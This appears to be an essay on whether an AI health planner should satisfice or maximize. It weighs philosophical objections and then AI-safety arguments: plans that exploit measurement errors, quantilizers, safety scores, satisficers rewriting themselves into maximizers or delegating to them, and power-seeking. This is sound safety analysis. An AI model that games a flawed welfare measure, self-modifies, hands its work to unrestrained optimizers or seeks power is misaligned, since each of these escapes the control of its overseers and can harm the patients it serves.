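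A planner that doubts an improvement is real can also look indifferent to it. Suppose a risk-sensitive satisficer with an aspiration of 0.3 has sent one letter 200 times with 40% success and another ten times with 90% success. It values the first at 200 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 20 and the second at 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6, so it keeps sending the first. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi defend this preference as caution about options that only seem satisfactory. We can infer the planner's aims from the free-improvement test only if the planner knows that the improvement is real, which is why Tucker's definitions assume full knowledge.

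Cheaper computation can also make a capped planner look like a cost-based one. A capped planner will use it to recheck its forecast and slightly raise its already very high chance of reaching 1,000. Its computing bill may rise as much as a cost-based planner's, so the tester has to look at the level it is trying to reach. And if the planner's aspiration moves towards recent results, as in Simon's account, it will rise after cheap computing has made good plans easy to find. Over several years, the planner's stopping points could then resemble those of a planner that follows 1 − √(2c).

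The free offer may separate these two planners. Once its aspiration has caught up with its results, a drifting planner with an acceptance rule can still decline the nurse's extra life-year, while a cost-based planner accepts it at any level. But if the drifting planner breaks ties by welfare, it accepts the life-year too. The tester would then have to change the price of checking suddenly and see whether the stopping level changes at once or only after a few years of better results.

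## The case that indifference is a moral defect

A planner with an acceptance rule may turn down the nurse's life-year even when there is no reason against accepting it. Many philosophers would call that a mistake, however much welfare the planner has already secured. Their main argument needs only two premises.

### Passing over the better option for no reason

Tucker calls this argument the Insufficient Reason Objection and names its premises:

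1. Sufficiency: if one option is better than another, the agent has some reason to choose it, even if the other is good enough.
2. Necessity: if the agent has a reason to choose the better option, it may choose the other only if it has a countervailing consideration.

The satisfied planner has no reason against the new van route, because the route secures the same 1,000 life-years plus one more. Given both premises, the planner can't appropriately refuse it.

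The philosopher David Schmidtz says that whatever makes an option superior is also a reason to choose it, which is hard to deny. *We Are Optimizers* objects on behalf of a character called Moe, who agrees that a 20% better price is better, other things being equal, but doesn't think this gives him a better reason to choose it. The paper argues that equating the better price with the better reason presupposes that satisficing is irrational. This objection has some force for prices, since a person may have no use for more money, but much less for life-years, where the better option gives somebody another year of life.

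In *Satisficing consequentialism*, Pettit and Slote (1984) debated whether consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, may settle for less than the best. Slote proposed that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Pettit replied that a consequentialist can have good, if inconclusive, reasons to prefer a policy of satisficing, but that without such a reason the policy is irrational for anyone, consequentialist or not. Saving staff time gives a planner a reason of this kind to stop searching, but the planner has no such reason to refuse an improvement that is already worked out and has no drawbacks.

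In Slote's best-known example, you have had a good lunch and aren't hungry, but you would still enjoy an afternoon snack of a chocolate bar or a soft drink, and both are free and close by. It seems fine to decline. But Slote explains this case as he explains the house-seller, by treating not needing more as a countervailing consideration, so Tucker thinks Slote may accept both premises.

Tucker accepts Sufficiency and rejects Necessity. He distinguishes a reason's requiring strength from its justifying strength. A reason with requiring strength makes it inappropriate not to choose an option, unless something counteracts that reason. The pain of an operation requires you to refuse it, but not if the operation would save your life. A reason with justifying strength makes it appropriate to choose an option, unless there is a strong enough requirement to do otherwise. The pleasure of a snack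 justifies eating it, unless that would leave your hungry child with nothing.

If some reasons justify a choice without requiring it, a person can ignore them without needing an excuse. Tucker proposes that a better option's greater value is a reason of this kind once the alternative is good enough. If the alternative is not good enough, that greater value both justifies and requires choosing the better option. He calls this view Asymmetry, and if it is true, Necessity is false.

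Critics have offered surprisingly little against such reasons. According to Tucker, the most impressive defence of the critics' view in the literature on satisficing is Shelly Kagan's remark that such reasons are "hard to imagine" and "hard to understand". Tucker replies that making a choice appropriate and making its alternatives inappropriate are plainly different roles, so anyone who thinks that nothing can play one without the other needs to argue for that. He adds that if satisficers believe Asymmetry, then assuming Necessity amounts to assuming that they are wrong.

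This is a good reply to the claim that satisficing is obviously irrational. It doesn't show that satisficing is ever appropriate, as Tucker acknowledges by calling the result a stalemate. The reply is also much easier to accept for the snack than for the health service. In stating Asymmetry, Tucker stipulates that an option is good enough if the agent is well-off in it. The person who declines the chocolate is the same person who has had lunch, but the planner declines on behalf of a patient, and the 1,000 life-years that make the total good enough belong to other people.

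Another objection is that satisficing is incoherent, because it involves choosing a worse means to one's own end. Tucker answers that this depends on the end. Choosing 9 million units of well-being over 9 million and one frustrates the aim of someone who ultimately wants as much well-being as possible, but not of someone who ultimately wants at least 9 million. By the same reasoning, a planner built to reach 1,000 life-years is coherent when it ignores the next one, though its aim may still be bad.

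### When the agent makes things worse

Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing forms of consequentialism permit the gratuitous prevention of goodness. He argued that when an outcome would already be better than good enough, these theories can allow an agent to make it worse even though nothing is gained.

Suppose the region's existing services will secure 1,200 life-years if the planner does nothing, and no plan would secure more. The planner cancels some clinics, which cuts the total to 1,000, saves no money and helps nobody. Under Bradley's absolute rule, with the threshold at 1,000, the planner has acted rightly.

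Comparative rules limit the damage without ruling it out:

| Rule | Lowest total the planner may bring about | Life-years it may prevent |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| At least 95% of the best | 1,140 | 60 |
| Within 50 of the best | 1,150 | 50 |
| At least 1,000 and at least 95% of the best | 1,140 | 60 |
| Maximize | 1,200 | 0 |

Bradley also says that there is no reason not to do what is best in such cases. Tucker disagrees. He argues that if an agent can have 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one, the goodness of the 9 million is a reason to choose them, and a reason to choose one option is a reason to reject the others. He compares this to giving 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack. On a crude utilitarian view that ignores who gets the benefit, the same 50 units justify choosing either man, so one reason can support each of two incompatible choices.

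That answer doesn't work well for the cancelled clinics. The 1,000 life-years would have come about anyway, so it is hard to see how they could be a reason to intervene. Rogers makes this point about a man named Smith, who eats a cookie. Smith would have had the same pleasure, and others would have had more, if he had left it alone, so his enjoyment of the cookie presumably isn't a reason to eat it.

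Smith's cookie is also a counterexample to an early repair that Rogers considers, which requires the situation after an act to have at least as much value as the situation before it. This rule allows an agent to prevent improvements that were already on their way. If the region stands at 1,000 life-years in June and is heading for 1,200, a planner that freezes it at 1,000 satisfies the rule but prevents a gain of 200.

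### Losses above the aspiration

An acceptance rule depends only on the resulting total. It doesn't take into account what would happen without the planner, so it doesn't distinguish between failing to add the 200 life-years above 1,000 and causing their loss. A planner that is indifferent to gains above A is therefore also indifferent to losses above A. A designer who finds it harmless that the planner ignores the nurse's new route must also accept that the same rule allows the planner to scrap the route after she has introduced it.

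Most people would judge the two cases differently. Failing to provide a benefit can look like a minor fault, or none, while taking it away from people who were about to enjoy it looks much worse. Rogers mentions a related distinction, credited to Earl Conee. Someone who picks the less enjoyable of two films rules out the better evening, whereas Smith interrupts something already under way. Rogers doubts that this matters much for his argument, but it matters for the planner's design. A rule about totals can't express the difference, so a designer who wants the planner to respect it needs more than such a rule.

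One could add a tie-breaker that leaves things alone unless there is a reason to change them. This would protect the 1,200 life-years that will come about unaided and the route the nurse has already changed, but only from pointless interference. A planner that puts lower cost first would still cancel the clinics to save a euro.

A stronger addition forbids any act that leaves the total lower than it would have been if the planner had done nothing. That rules out Bradley's case, but it still allows a strange use of effort. If inaction would yield 1,200 life-years, and the planner can use one spare van to add either one life-year or 100 at the same cost, the rule still permits it to add only one.

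Capped utility is only slightly better at protecting a surplus. Suppose again that the outcome has a standard deviation of 20 life-years around the forecast. If the planner gives up 200 life-years, lowering the forecast from 1,200 to 1,000, its expected capped utility falls by about 8. That gives it some reason to keep them, but far less than a loss of 200 life-years warrants. If it gives up only 100, its expected capped utility falls by about a millionth of a life-year, so anything else it values more than that would justify the loss.

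Tim Mulgan showed in 2001 how permissive satisficing can be. In his example, as retold in Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), a runaway trolley is carrying ten people towards a cliff. An agent can stop it either by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track or by shooting a bystander, Bob, whose body will fall in its way. Both options save the ten, but shooting Bob ends one life, so it achieves about 90% of the good available. A satisficing rule that accepts 90% of the best outcome therefore permits the agent to shoot Bob, even though she could use the sandbag instead.

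Critics have long complained that maximizing consequentialism also allows murder, as when a surgeon secretly kills one person and uses the organs to save five. Slater notes that the maximizer can at least answer that the killing had the best consequences. A satisficer who permits the shooting of Bob can't give that answer, because using the sandbag would have been better by the satisficer's own standard.

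### Excusing the agent because of its burden

The usual response is to allow less than the best only where the best would be too demanding for the agent. Bradley considers a version suggested by Garrett Cullity, on which a good enough act is permissible if every better one would leave the agent worse off. He grants that this view doesn't allow gratuitous prevention of goodness, since the agent always benefits from not doing better. He still rejects it because it lets the agent prevent a much better outcome to avoid a small loss. Rogers calls this inappropriate, as opposed to gratuitous, prevention of goodness, and tries to rule out both.

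Rogers's repair requires the agent's sacrifice to be comparatively significant. A person may decline to impoverish herself to help a stranger, but she may not let a stranger suffer badly to avoid a trivial inconvenience. Rogers admits that he has no precise algorithm for comparing sacrifices and that the judgments will be largely intuitive.

The final version of Rogers's view also covers a case like Slote's snack. Trent is relaxing on a bench and could walk to a stand for a candy bar. He would enjoy it, so getting it would be no real sacrifice, yet requiring him to get up seems excessive. Rogers therefore allows an agent to pass up a better outcome if it isn't "appreciably" greater, and what counts as appreciable depends partly on the effort needed to reach it. For Trent, having to stand up, walk over and ask for the candy bar is enough to make the small extra pleasure optional.

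The same standard is strict for an agent that makes no such sacrifices. Rogers says even a somewhat greater value counts as appreciably greater when the agent can secure it with minimal sacrifice. A planner that can adopt the nurse's route without any sacrifice would then have to take the life-year. John Turri, who also defends this approach, says he sees no interesting sense in which it is too demanding to require a better outcome from someone who sacrifices nothing for it.

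Mulgan replies to Turri that a view of this kind is no longer consequentialist, because it defines obligations partly by burdens on the agent instead of only by features of outcomes. Whether the view counts as consequentialist doesn't matter for the health planner, because either way the permission now depends on the burden and disappears without it.

Chappell argues for measuring the agent's burden by willpower rather than by money or welfare. Suppose you could save many lives by donating part of your savings, but have never considered doing so. Now suppose instead that you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, grew used to the idea in your dreams, and only have to refrain from cancelling it. The financial loss is the same, but donating is less demanding in the second case. Chappell concludes that a moral demand is burdensome because of the effort of will it takes.

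He holds that morality can require as much effort as an adequately concerned person would be willing to exert. A person's vices therefore don't reduce what morality requires of him. A selfish man finds it hard to help, but his selfishness is itself a lack of concern, so he has to make a greater effort to compensate. Someone who enjoys preventing good outcomes has to make whatever effort it takes to resist the urge.

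Chappell's view forbids the planner from pointlessly cancelling the clinics, because leaving them alone takes no more effort and does more good. The view also deals correctly with a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, or you can let your arms be crushed to save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. But if you are going to lose your arms anyway, you have to save both children.

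Slater changes the case so that the second child has a cold, and the thought of catching it makes saving both very slightly harder. On Chappell's view, you weren't required to make any effort, and saving one child is now the best you can do at that exact level of effort, so you may leave the other to die. Slater builds similar cases by starting with a situation in which the agent may do nothing, then adding one option that does a little good with some effort and another that does vastly more good with slightly more effort. The theory permits the middle option, even if it involves a murder that the slightly harder option avoids.

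A budget in place of willpower gives a planner the same problem. Suppose the designer treats €1 million as an acceptable cost, and the planner has three plans:

| Plan | Cost | Life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | €1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Extended | €1,200,000 | 1,010 |
| Full | €1,210,000 | 1,300 |

The planner may choose the extended plan, because no plan costing €1,200,000 or less does better. It would then have exceeded its budget by €200,000 to gain ten life-years but declined to spend another €10,000 to gain 290 more.

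Chappell says that it is never permissible to do just a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, so he needs to rule such cases out. Slater considers several ways to do this, including a rule that the agent must choose the best option at roughly the same level of effort. But suppose a donor finds anything from £50 to £99 about equally hard to give, and £100 noticeably harder. If £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, the rule requires her to give £99, which saves one child and buys some toys. If she has to check again at each new level, she may keep finding that a little more effort would do a little more good, until she has to give nearly everything.

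Another option is to forbid the agent from passing up significantly better results for a similar effort. If "significantly" means a large fraction of the good at stake, Bob's death stops being significant once there are a thousand people on the trolley. If it means a fixed amount, such as one life, a donor who has just saved one life must keep saving others as long as each takes only a few dollars more, yet someone who gives the bare minimum does nothing wrong.

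Slater finds it more promising to require the better option when the extra good is large enough relative to the extra effort. He objects, however, that someone who deeply hates Bob might find it agonizing to reach for the sandbag instead of the gun, and the extra effort could then be large enough to permit the murder. Measuring effort by what a typical person would find hard avoids this problem, but it abandons the idea that what matters is how hard the act is for the actual agent.

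This last objection is serious for a theory about people. A planner doesn't hate Bob unless its designer has counted something like hatred as a cost, so the ratio rule may suit it quite well. If each life-year is worth up to €10,000, for example, the rule requires the full plan over the basic one, because its 300 extra life-years cost €700 each. But this is cost-based stopping, in which the number 1,000 plays no role.

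Effort-based views can also be too strict. Slater imagines taking his mother to his favourite restaurant instead of hers, when he could permissibly have stayed at home. If both trips take the same effort and her favourite would produce slightly more happiness, his choice is wrong on Chappell's view. That seems harsh for a son, who has tastes of his own, but about right for an AI planner, which doesn't prefer one van route to another for its own enjoyment.

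### Whether a lower requirement asks less

The repairs all assume that morality becomes less demanding when it requires less. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, disputes this. A town may have a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everybody considers useless. It would be odd to worry about the law's requirements, because they give people hardly any reason to do anything. Case concludes that a moral theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things.

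By that measure, lowering the requirement may change nothing. Maximizing and satisficing consequentialism can give the same account of how good each option is and how much reason there is to choose it, and differ only in which options count as wrong. In Case's example, Sally can buy Susan either of two equally priced presents, and the better one would give Susan 25 more units of pleasure. Even if buying any present goes beyond what satisficing consequentialism requires, the better present still ranks 25 units higher under the theory. If those rankings determine what Sally has most reason to do, satisficing consequentialism is as demanding for her as maximizing consequentialism.

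An obvious reply is that it is fitting to blame people for doing wrong, but not for merely doing less than the best. Case answers that this reply depends on further assumptions about blame that consequentialists needn't accept. He imagines two theories that agree on the total strength of a man's reasons to act and disagree only about whether it is fitting to blame him if he doesn't. He suggests that the longer one thinks about these theories, the less clear it is that either is more demanding than the other.

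Case claims only that satisficing isn't less demanding in itself, and accepts that extra assumptions can make it less demanding. Tucker's Asymmetry may be one of those assumptions, because it changes the role of reasons above the threshold and not just the labels people give to acts. Without a similar assumption, the reason for the 1,001st life-year keeps its full strength under a satisficing theory, and an agent that ignores the life-year ignores a reason that counts under that theory.

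### An agent that sacrifices nothing

Cullity, Rogers and Chappell all base their defences on what the agent would have to give up to do better. A human doctor who stops after a long shift is tired and wants to see her children, whereas the planner doesn't get tired and has no children or savings. It may use resources that people need, such as electricity and staff time, but a linear maximizer that counts those people's welfare already takes this into account.

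Chappell accepts what follows for agents of this kind. If someone can do the most good with literally no effort, she has to do it. He discusses a man called Adam, who has taken a pill that suppresses his emotions and must choose between saving his best friend and saving five strangers. Adam judges it better to save the five and feels no resistance, though he knows that he will be devastated when the drug wears off. Assuming that saving the five really is best, Chappell thinks that Adam must save them, since he can't plead human weakness while the drug is working. Readers who pity Adam will mostly be thinking of the grief that awaits him, and a planning system presumably has nothing like that ahead of it. (If a system did have welfare of its own, its interests would belong in the total with everyone else's.)

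The remaining defence must therefore rest on the value of the outcome itself. Tucker (2021) offers such a defence in *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing*. He argues that, unless something countervails, even a perfect God must make each creature's life good enough, but need not make it as good as possible. God doesn't get tired and gives up nothing by doing more, so Tucker cannot, and does not, appeal to the agent's burden.

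Tucker calls his threshold full goodness. A life is fully good if it has all the goodness it ought to have, and deprived if it lacks some of that goodness. A person who can't see is deprived, but no one is deprived for lacking omniscience, and Einstein wasn't deprived of intelligence even though he could have been a little cleverer. A fully good life can still get better, and Tucker claims that God's reasons to improve it beyond that point justify doing so but don't require it.

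Tucker supports the threshold with an imagined person called Singleton, whose whole life contains one unit of pleasure and no pain. If pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad, her life contains something good and nothing bad. Yet her life seems very bad, specifically with respect to pleasure and pain. Tucker explains that her life is deprived because a human life ought to have more pleasure than that.

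He then argues that the structure of reasons should match the structure of value. It makes sense that God ought to improve a life that ought to be better, but it would be odd if God still had to improve a life that is already as good as it ought to be. Views on which reasons always or never require improvement miss this difference. He thinks other thresholds do worse, because a life barely worth living is too low a standard and flourishing seems to differ from an ordinary good life only in degree.

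Tucker's argument is the most promising defence of satisficing for an agent without burdens, but it gives little support to a planner with an aspiration of 1,000 life-years. His threshold applies to each creature, and to every respect in which its life can be good. A region can secure 1,000 life-years while a child in it dies of measles, and an early death is clearly a deprivation. The reason to save the child therefore still has requiring strength, whatever the region's total. Tucker also limits his argument to the reasons that an individual's well-being gives God, and notes that reasons to promote the overall value of the world could have a different structure.

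Most of what the satisfied planner does is therefore wrong under this defence. If it cancels clinics and brings the total from 1,200 down to 1,000, most of the 200 lost life-years will be ones that people ought to have had. Some small gains may fall above the threshold. It is hard to say whether a contented woman of 95 is due another year, and someone who thinks she isn't could treat that year as optional.

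A critic could say that reasons to improve a life keep some requiring strength even above full goodness, though much less than below it. Tucker replies that his view fits better because a deprived life and a fully good one differ in kind. But a sharp drop in strength would also mark a boundary. Whether any strength remains matters greatly in practice for a planner that gives nothing up, because even a faint requirement would oblige it to take the gain if nothing opposed it. The planner may refuse only if the requirement falls to zero, and the intuition that nobody is owed a perfect life doesn't settle whether it does.

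### Contentment, achievement and pain

Another possibility is that, for some goods but not all, further gains stop mattering morally above a certain level. Hurka defends a version of this view, in which satisficing against an absolute threshold is attractive for subjective goods such as pleasure and contentment but unattractive for achievement, knowledge and the development of talent.

Slote's main evidence for contentment is his example of a snack. If you feel fine after lunch, you don't have to make yourself feel better, and a bystander doesn't have to bring you a chocolate, though she would have to help if you were miserable. Hurka rejects the claim, which he finds in Joseph Raz, that a happy person can't become happier. He claims instead that once someone is simply happy, morality doesn't require anyone to make her happier.

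Achievement seems different, because Bach or Einstein could have reached any ordinary standard with little effort. If the duty to develop one's talents stopped at that standard, the most gifted people would have the least to do, and Hurka finds this unacceptable. He thinks ordinary language also supports the distinction, since people speak of simply being content, while terms such as "excellence" and "perfection" suggest going as far as possible. He presents this as a balance of intuitions, not a proof, and acknowledges that many utilitarians have wanted to maximize happiness. His argument about Bach also concerns a duty to oneself, so it doesn't directly establish how much a health planner should do for a patient who wants to play the violin a little better.

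Hurka's threshold applies to each person, so whether the planner has to provide a small gain depends on how well off the patient already is. One patient is content and would enjoy a slightly better view from her room. Another is in severe pain, which the same effort would slightly reduce. The planner may leave the first patient as she is, but it has to help the second. If it could remove all of the second patient's pain with no downside, it would have to do so.

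Hurka's view doesn't support setting an aspiration level for the region's total, because the planner would have no reason to help either patient once the total reached that level.

Indifference may be a defect even when the person who would benefit is already content. The judgment that a bystander needn't fetch the chocolate may depend on her having to get up, which is how Rogers explains the case of Trent on his bench. Suppose instead that a machine is about to deliver the chocolate without any effort from her, and she presses a button to stop it for no reason. The bystander has done something mean, even though the person who would have enjoyed the chocolate was perfectly content. If that is right, a person's contentment may excuse others from adding to her pleasure, but it doesn't excuse them for pointlessly taking pleasure away from her. A planner that is indifferent above the threshold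 doesn't distinguish between these two ways of leaving her with less pleasure.

It is also doubtful that a threshold suited to snacks applies to healthy life-years. Being content today doesn't mean that a person has had enough years of life. If the threshold applied to the contentment in a whole life, a woman who had already enjoyed forty happy years might have reached it, and a planner that could save her without sacrificing anything would be free to let her die. Hurka's examples don't support that conclusion, because they concern how good someone feels at a given moment and don't address how long she should live. A year of life also contains things other than contentment, such as work, learning and friendship, and Hurka thinks that more of at least some of these is always worth pursuing.

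## The case that indifference makes an AI system safer

So far, W has stood for the welfare the region actually gets. A real planner works from a measure of welfare, and any such measure contains mistakes. Suppose the health records count patients as healthy in every month they don't visit a clinic. A plan that moved the clinics out of reach would score extremely well while people died of untreated illness.

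The safety case for satisficing is that a search for the last unit of measured welfare tends to find plans that exploit measurement errors. Real improvements to a decent health service are hard to find and usually small, but a mistake in the records can add thousands of life-years on paper. If any plan exploits such a mistake, it will probably rank highest, and a maximizer will choose it.

This argument depends on forecast errors that are rare, large and in the plan's favour. If every plan's forecast is instead equally likely to be too high or too low by similar amounts, the plan with the highest forecast will usually do worse than predicted, but it is still the best bet.

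### What a flawed plan costs

Suppose 100 plans pass the planner's acceptance rule. If all of them are sound, they are worth 1,100 life-years on average and the best is worth 1,200. But there is a probability p that one of the 100 is flawed. The flawed plan is measured at 5,000 life-years, but its true value is −500 because it destroys 500 more life-years than it secures.

A maximizer takes the flawed plan whenever there is one, so its expected true result is

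(1 − p) × 1,200 + p × (−500) = 1,200 − 1,700p.

A planner that picks at random from the 100 has only a 1-in-100 chance of hitting the flawed plan. If there is one, its average result is (99 × 1,100 − 500) / 100 = 1,084, so overall it expects

(1 − p) × 1,100 + p × 1,084 = 1,100 − 16p.

The two are equal when p = 100/1,684, or about 6%.

| Chance that a flawed plan exists | Maximizer | Random choice |
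|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 1,183 | 1,100 |
| 6% | 1,098 | 1,099 |
| 20% | 860 | 1,097 |
| 50% | 350 | 1,092 |

Below 6%, indifference is a net loss. At 1%, the region gives up 83 life-years a year for protection that isn't worth the price.

The break-even point depends on how much the planner gives up by choosing at random. If the best sound plan were worth 1,101, only one life-year above the average, random choice would be better once the chance of a flaw passed about 1 in 1,600. So the argument is strongest for small gains, because even a slight chance of a flaw can outweigh them.

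The maximizer's expected result also depends on how many plans it considers. Suppose each plan has an independent 1-in-1,600 chance of being flawed. The chance that at least one is flawed is about 6% among 100 plans and 46% among 1,000. With 1,000 plans, the maximizer's expected result falls to about 410 life-years, if the average and the best sound plan stay the same, while random choice still yields about 1,099. A maximizer with a faulty measure can therefore do worse with more computing power, because it can examine more plans.

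This protection comes from the random choice, not from the aspiration alone. A capped planner would also pick the flawed plan, because it keeps seeking more certainty and a forecast of 5,000 looks safer than one of 1,200. A planner that breaks ties by welfare would pick it too.

Random choice works only if most of the acceptable plans are sound. If 40 of the 100 were flawed, it would yield 460 life-years on average. An aspiration also protects against bad measurement only if sound plans can reach it easily. In an epidemic year, when no sound plan gets above 700, only flawed plans measure 1,000, so the acceptance rule excludes every sound plan and the agent is certain to pick a disaster.

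Capping the measured value of plans would catch only crude errors. If good plans yield 1,200, the designer could bar any plan that measures more than 1,300. This is sensible, has almost no downside, and would exclude an implausible forecast of 5,000. But a flawed plan that measures 1,250 would get through and still score higher than every sound plan.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a more careful version of random choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

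For the health planner, the base distribution could reflect how often experienced health officials would draw up each plan. Ten versions of one plan that differ only in the colour of the vans would then share that plan's probability, so the duplicates would no longer make it more likely to be chosen.

The main safety result is a limit on harm that the utility function leaves out. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer multiplies the probability of each top plan by ten and drops the rest, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among officials. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and hidden costs are never negative, then

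expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the officials' plans is the flawed kind, which scores 5,000 life-years but is truly worth −500. The hidden loss is 5,500 life-years, so the expected hidden loss from an official's plan is 0.55. For a quantilizer, the expected hidden loss is at most 5.5 if q is 0.1 and at most 55 if q is 0.01.

If the officials' sound plans are spread evenly between 700 and 1,200 life-years, the results are as follows:

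| Fraction q | Average measured life-years | Average true life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as officials) | 950 | 950 |
| 0.1 | 1,179 | 1,173 |
| 0.01 | 1,236 | 1,181 |
| 0.001 | 1,580 | 1,030 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | −500 |

As the planner becomes more selective, the measured total keeps rising, but the true total peaks and then falls sharply. A designer sees only the measured column, so they have to choose q by deciding what multiple of the officials' hidden harm they would tolerate.

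A small gain usually doesn't change what a quantilizer chooses. With q at 0.1, the cut-off in this example is about 1,150 life-years. If somebody improves a plan from 1,180 to 1,181, its probability stays the same because it was already in the top tenth. If a plan improves from 1,149.5 to 1,150.5, it crosses the cut-off, and its probability rises from zero to ten times its base value while another plan drops out. If every plan gains one life-year, the ranking doesn't change and the region gets the extra year.

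The quantilizer has no aspiration level, meaning no total that counts as enough. It selects plans by their rank, so in an epidemic year it still picks from the best tenth of what officials would do, with at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of picking a flawed plan.

*When to use quantilization* describes the true value of an action as its stated utility plus a term for whatever the designer left out. If that term can only be harmful, quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. Any rule that raises some action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q has a worse guarantee, because that action might carry all the hidden harm. Maximizing utility minus a penalty for unusual actions doesn't solve this problem, because the agent still tends to settle on a single action, and nothing limits that action's hidden harm.

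Other assumptions favour other rules. If hidden harm cannot exceed some amount c, a maximizer is guaranteed at least U − c, which may be good enough. But in the health example, that guarantee is 5,000 − 5,500 = −500 life-years, while copying the officials guarantees about 950. If the designer may have left out enormous benefits as well as enormous harms, only copying has a guarantee, because the officials' hidden benefits and harms might cancel out on average, while a quantilizer could select the actions with hidden harms and exclude those with hidden benefits.

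That last case is worrying for a health service, because officials may do some work whose main value never appears in the records, such as maintaining a laboratory that would catch the next epidemic early. A quantilizer drops plans that include such work if they score slightly worse on measured life-years.

The base distribution also has to be trustworthy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that one should be able to sample from it many times without ever getting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down explicitly. It suggests training a model on what people do, but a planner that relied on this model would inherit its mistakes.

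Repetition weakens the limit too. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One way this can happen is that increases in risk multiply across decisions. If a disaster requires three particular decisions in a row, and officials would make each with a probability of 1 in 100, the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under officials. A planner that quantilizes each decision separately with q at 0.1 can raise all three probabilities tenfold, making the chance 1 in 1,000. Quantilizing the year's policy as a whole would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the designer would then need a base distribution over whole years of policy, which is much harder to obtain.

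### Using the freedom for safety

Picking at random wastes some information. If 100 plans are all good enough, the planner might as well choose one that looks safe by some standard other than welfare. Dima and colleagues present an algorithm that lets the agent propose any action as long as it can balance the result, and they list several standards of this kind.

One standard is the agent's "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent could bring about. Suppose one plan leaves the health planner able to bring about 50 courses of events, and another raises the number to 5,000 by giving it direct control of ambulances and pharmacies. The scores are 3.9 and 8.5, and the planner should favour the first plan even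 if it uses its powers well under both. Another standard is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar work.

These scores can contain mistakes as well, and a search for the lowest possible score will find them. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against letting any of the scores settle the choice alone. They suggest choosing each action with a probability proportional to

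exp(−β × weighted sum of its safety scores),

where β sets how strongly the agent favours safe actions. With β at 1 and disordering potential as the only score, the planner would choose the plan with 50 courses of events over the one with 5,000 by odds of 100 to 1. They add that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, since a random action is very unlikely to be "special in a harmful way".

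A stricter designer might have the planner choose the safest plan and use welfare only to break ties. Any reduction in risk, however small, would then outweigh any gain in welfare. Suppose one plan secures 1,001 life-years and another secures 1,000, but the first has a one-in-a-billion higher chance of causing a disaster that would destroy 10,000 life-years. The planner would give up a whole life-year to avoid an expected loss of a hundred-thousandth of a life-year.

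Someone could defend giving up a life-year for a tiny gain in the safety score by saying that the score represents harms nobody knows how to measure in life-years, such as losing the ability to correct the system. That is a good reason to give safety a lot of weight, but not to let a difference in the ninth decimal place decide between plans. An exchange rate between safety and welfare would avoid this problem, but it would combine them into a single score, and a planner that maximized that score would exploit errors in both measures. Treating small differences in safety as ties is cruder, but it lets the planner choose the extra life-year when the safety scores are too close to distinguish the plans reliably.

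### Whether the indifference lasts

All these benefits disappear if the agent stops being indifferent. Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this could easily happen. For any goal, a maximizer's expected result is at least as good as a satisficer's. So a satisficer that has found a complicated way to reach its threshold could instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the work to the new version. This may be easier if the agent can rewrite its own program.

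As it stands, this shows only that becoming a maximizer is permissible. A planner that already has an acceptable plan is indifferent to rewriting itself, so whether it does depends on its tie-breaking rule.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which the satisficer does have a reason. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and is going on a game show. It starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, he offers her ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, since nine is enough, so her expected total as a satisficer is

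½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

A maximizer would wait for the ten, which has an expected value of nine. Sally can therefore reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

The health planner could face the same choice. Suppose a bad winter and a mild winter are equally likely, and a bad winter will yield 900 life-years whatever the planner does. In a mild winter, a plan worth 1,000 life-years becomes available in January and one worth 1,100 in March. The expected yield is 950 life-years if the planner accepts the January plan and 1,000 if it waits for the March plan.

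Sally's trouble comes from judging each offer separately. Other commenters point out that she could choose a whole strategy before the show, "refuse the nine and take the ten", and follow it without rewriting anything. Armstrong concludes from this that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. But it does so only when the threshold is hard to reach. If the health planner's aspiration were 940, both strategies would meet it, so the planner would be indifferent between them and its usual tie-breaker would decide.

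Even an agent that never changes itself could build a maximizer to do its work, and the maximizer might carry on after the agent was satisfied. MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid this, because they are unlikely to delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very rare in the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution is the plans officials would normally make, and one in a million of those plans hands the health service to an unrestrained optimizer. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 times. This protection depends on what officials normally do, so it would weaken if they got used to handing their planning over to powerful AI systems.

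Alexander Turner raised a different worry in 2021: that satisficers tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the point to many ways of making decisions. They simplify the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes, in which the player is killed at once by a ghost, survives and gets a cherry, or survives and gets an apple. Of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, two make dying best and four make surviving best.

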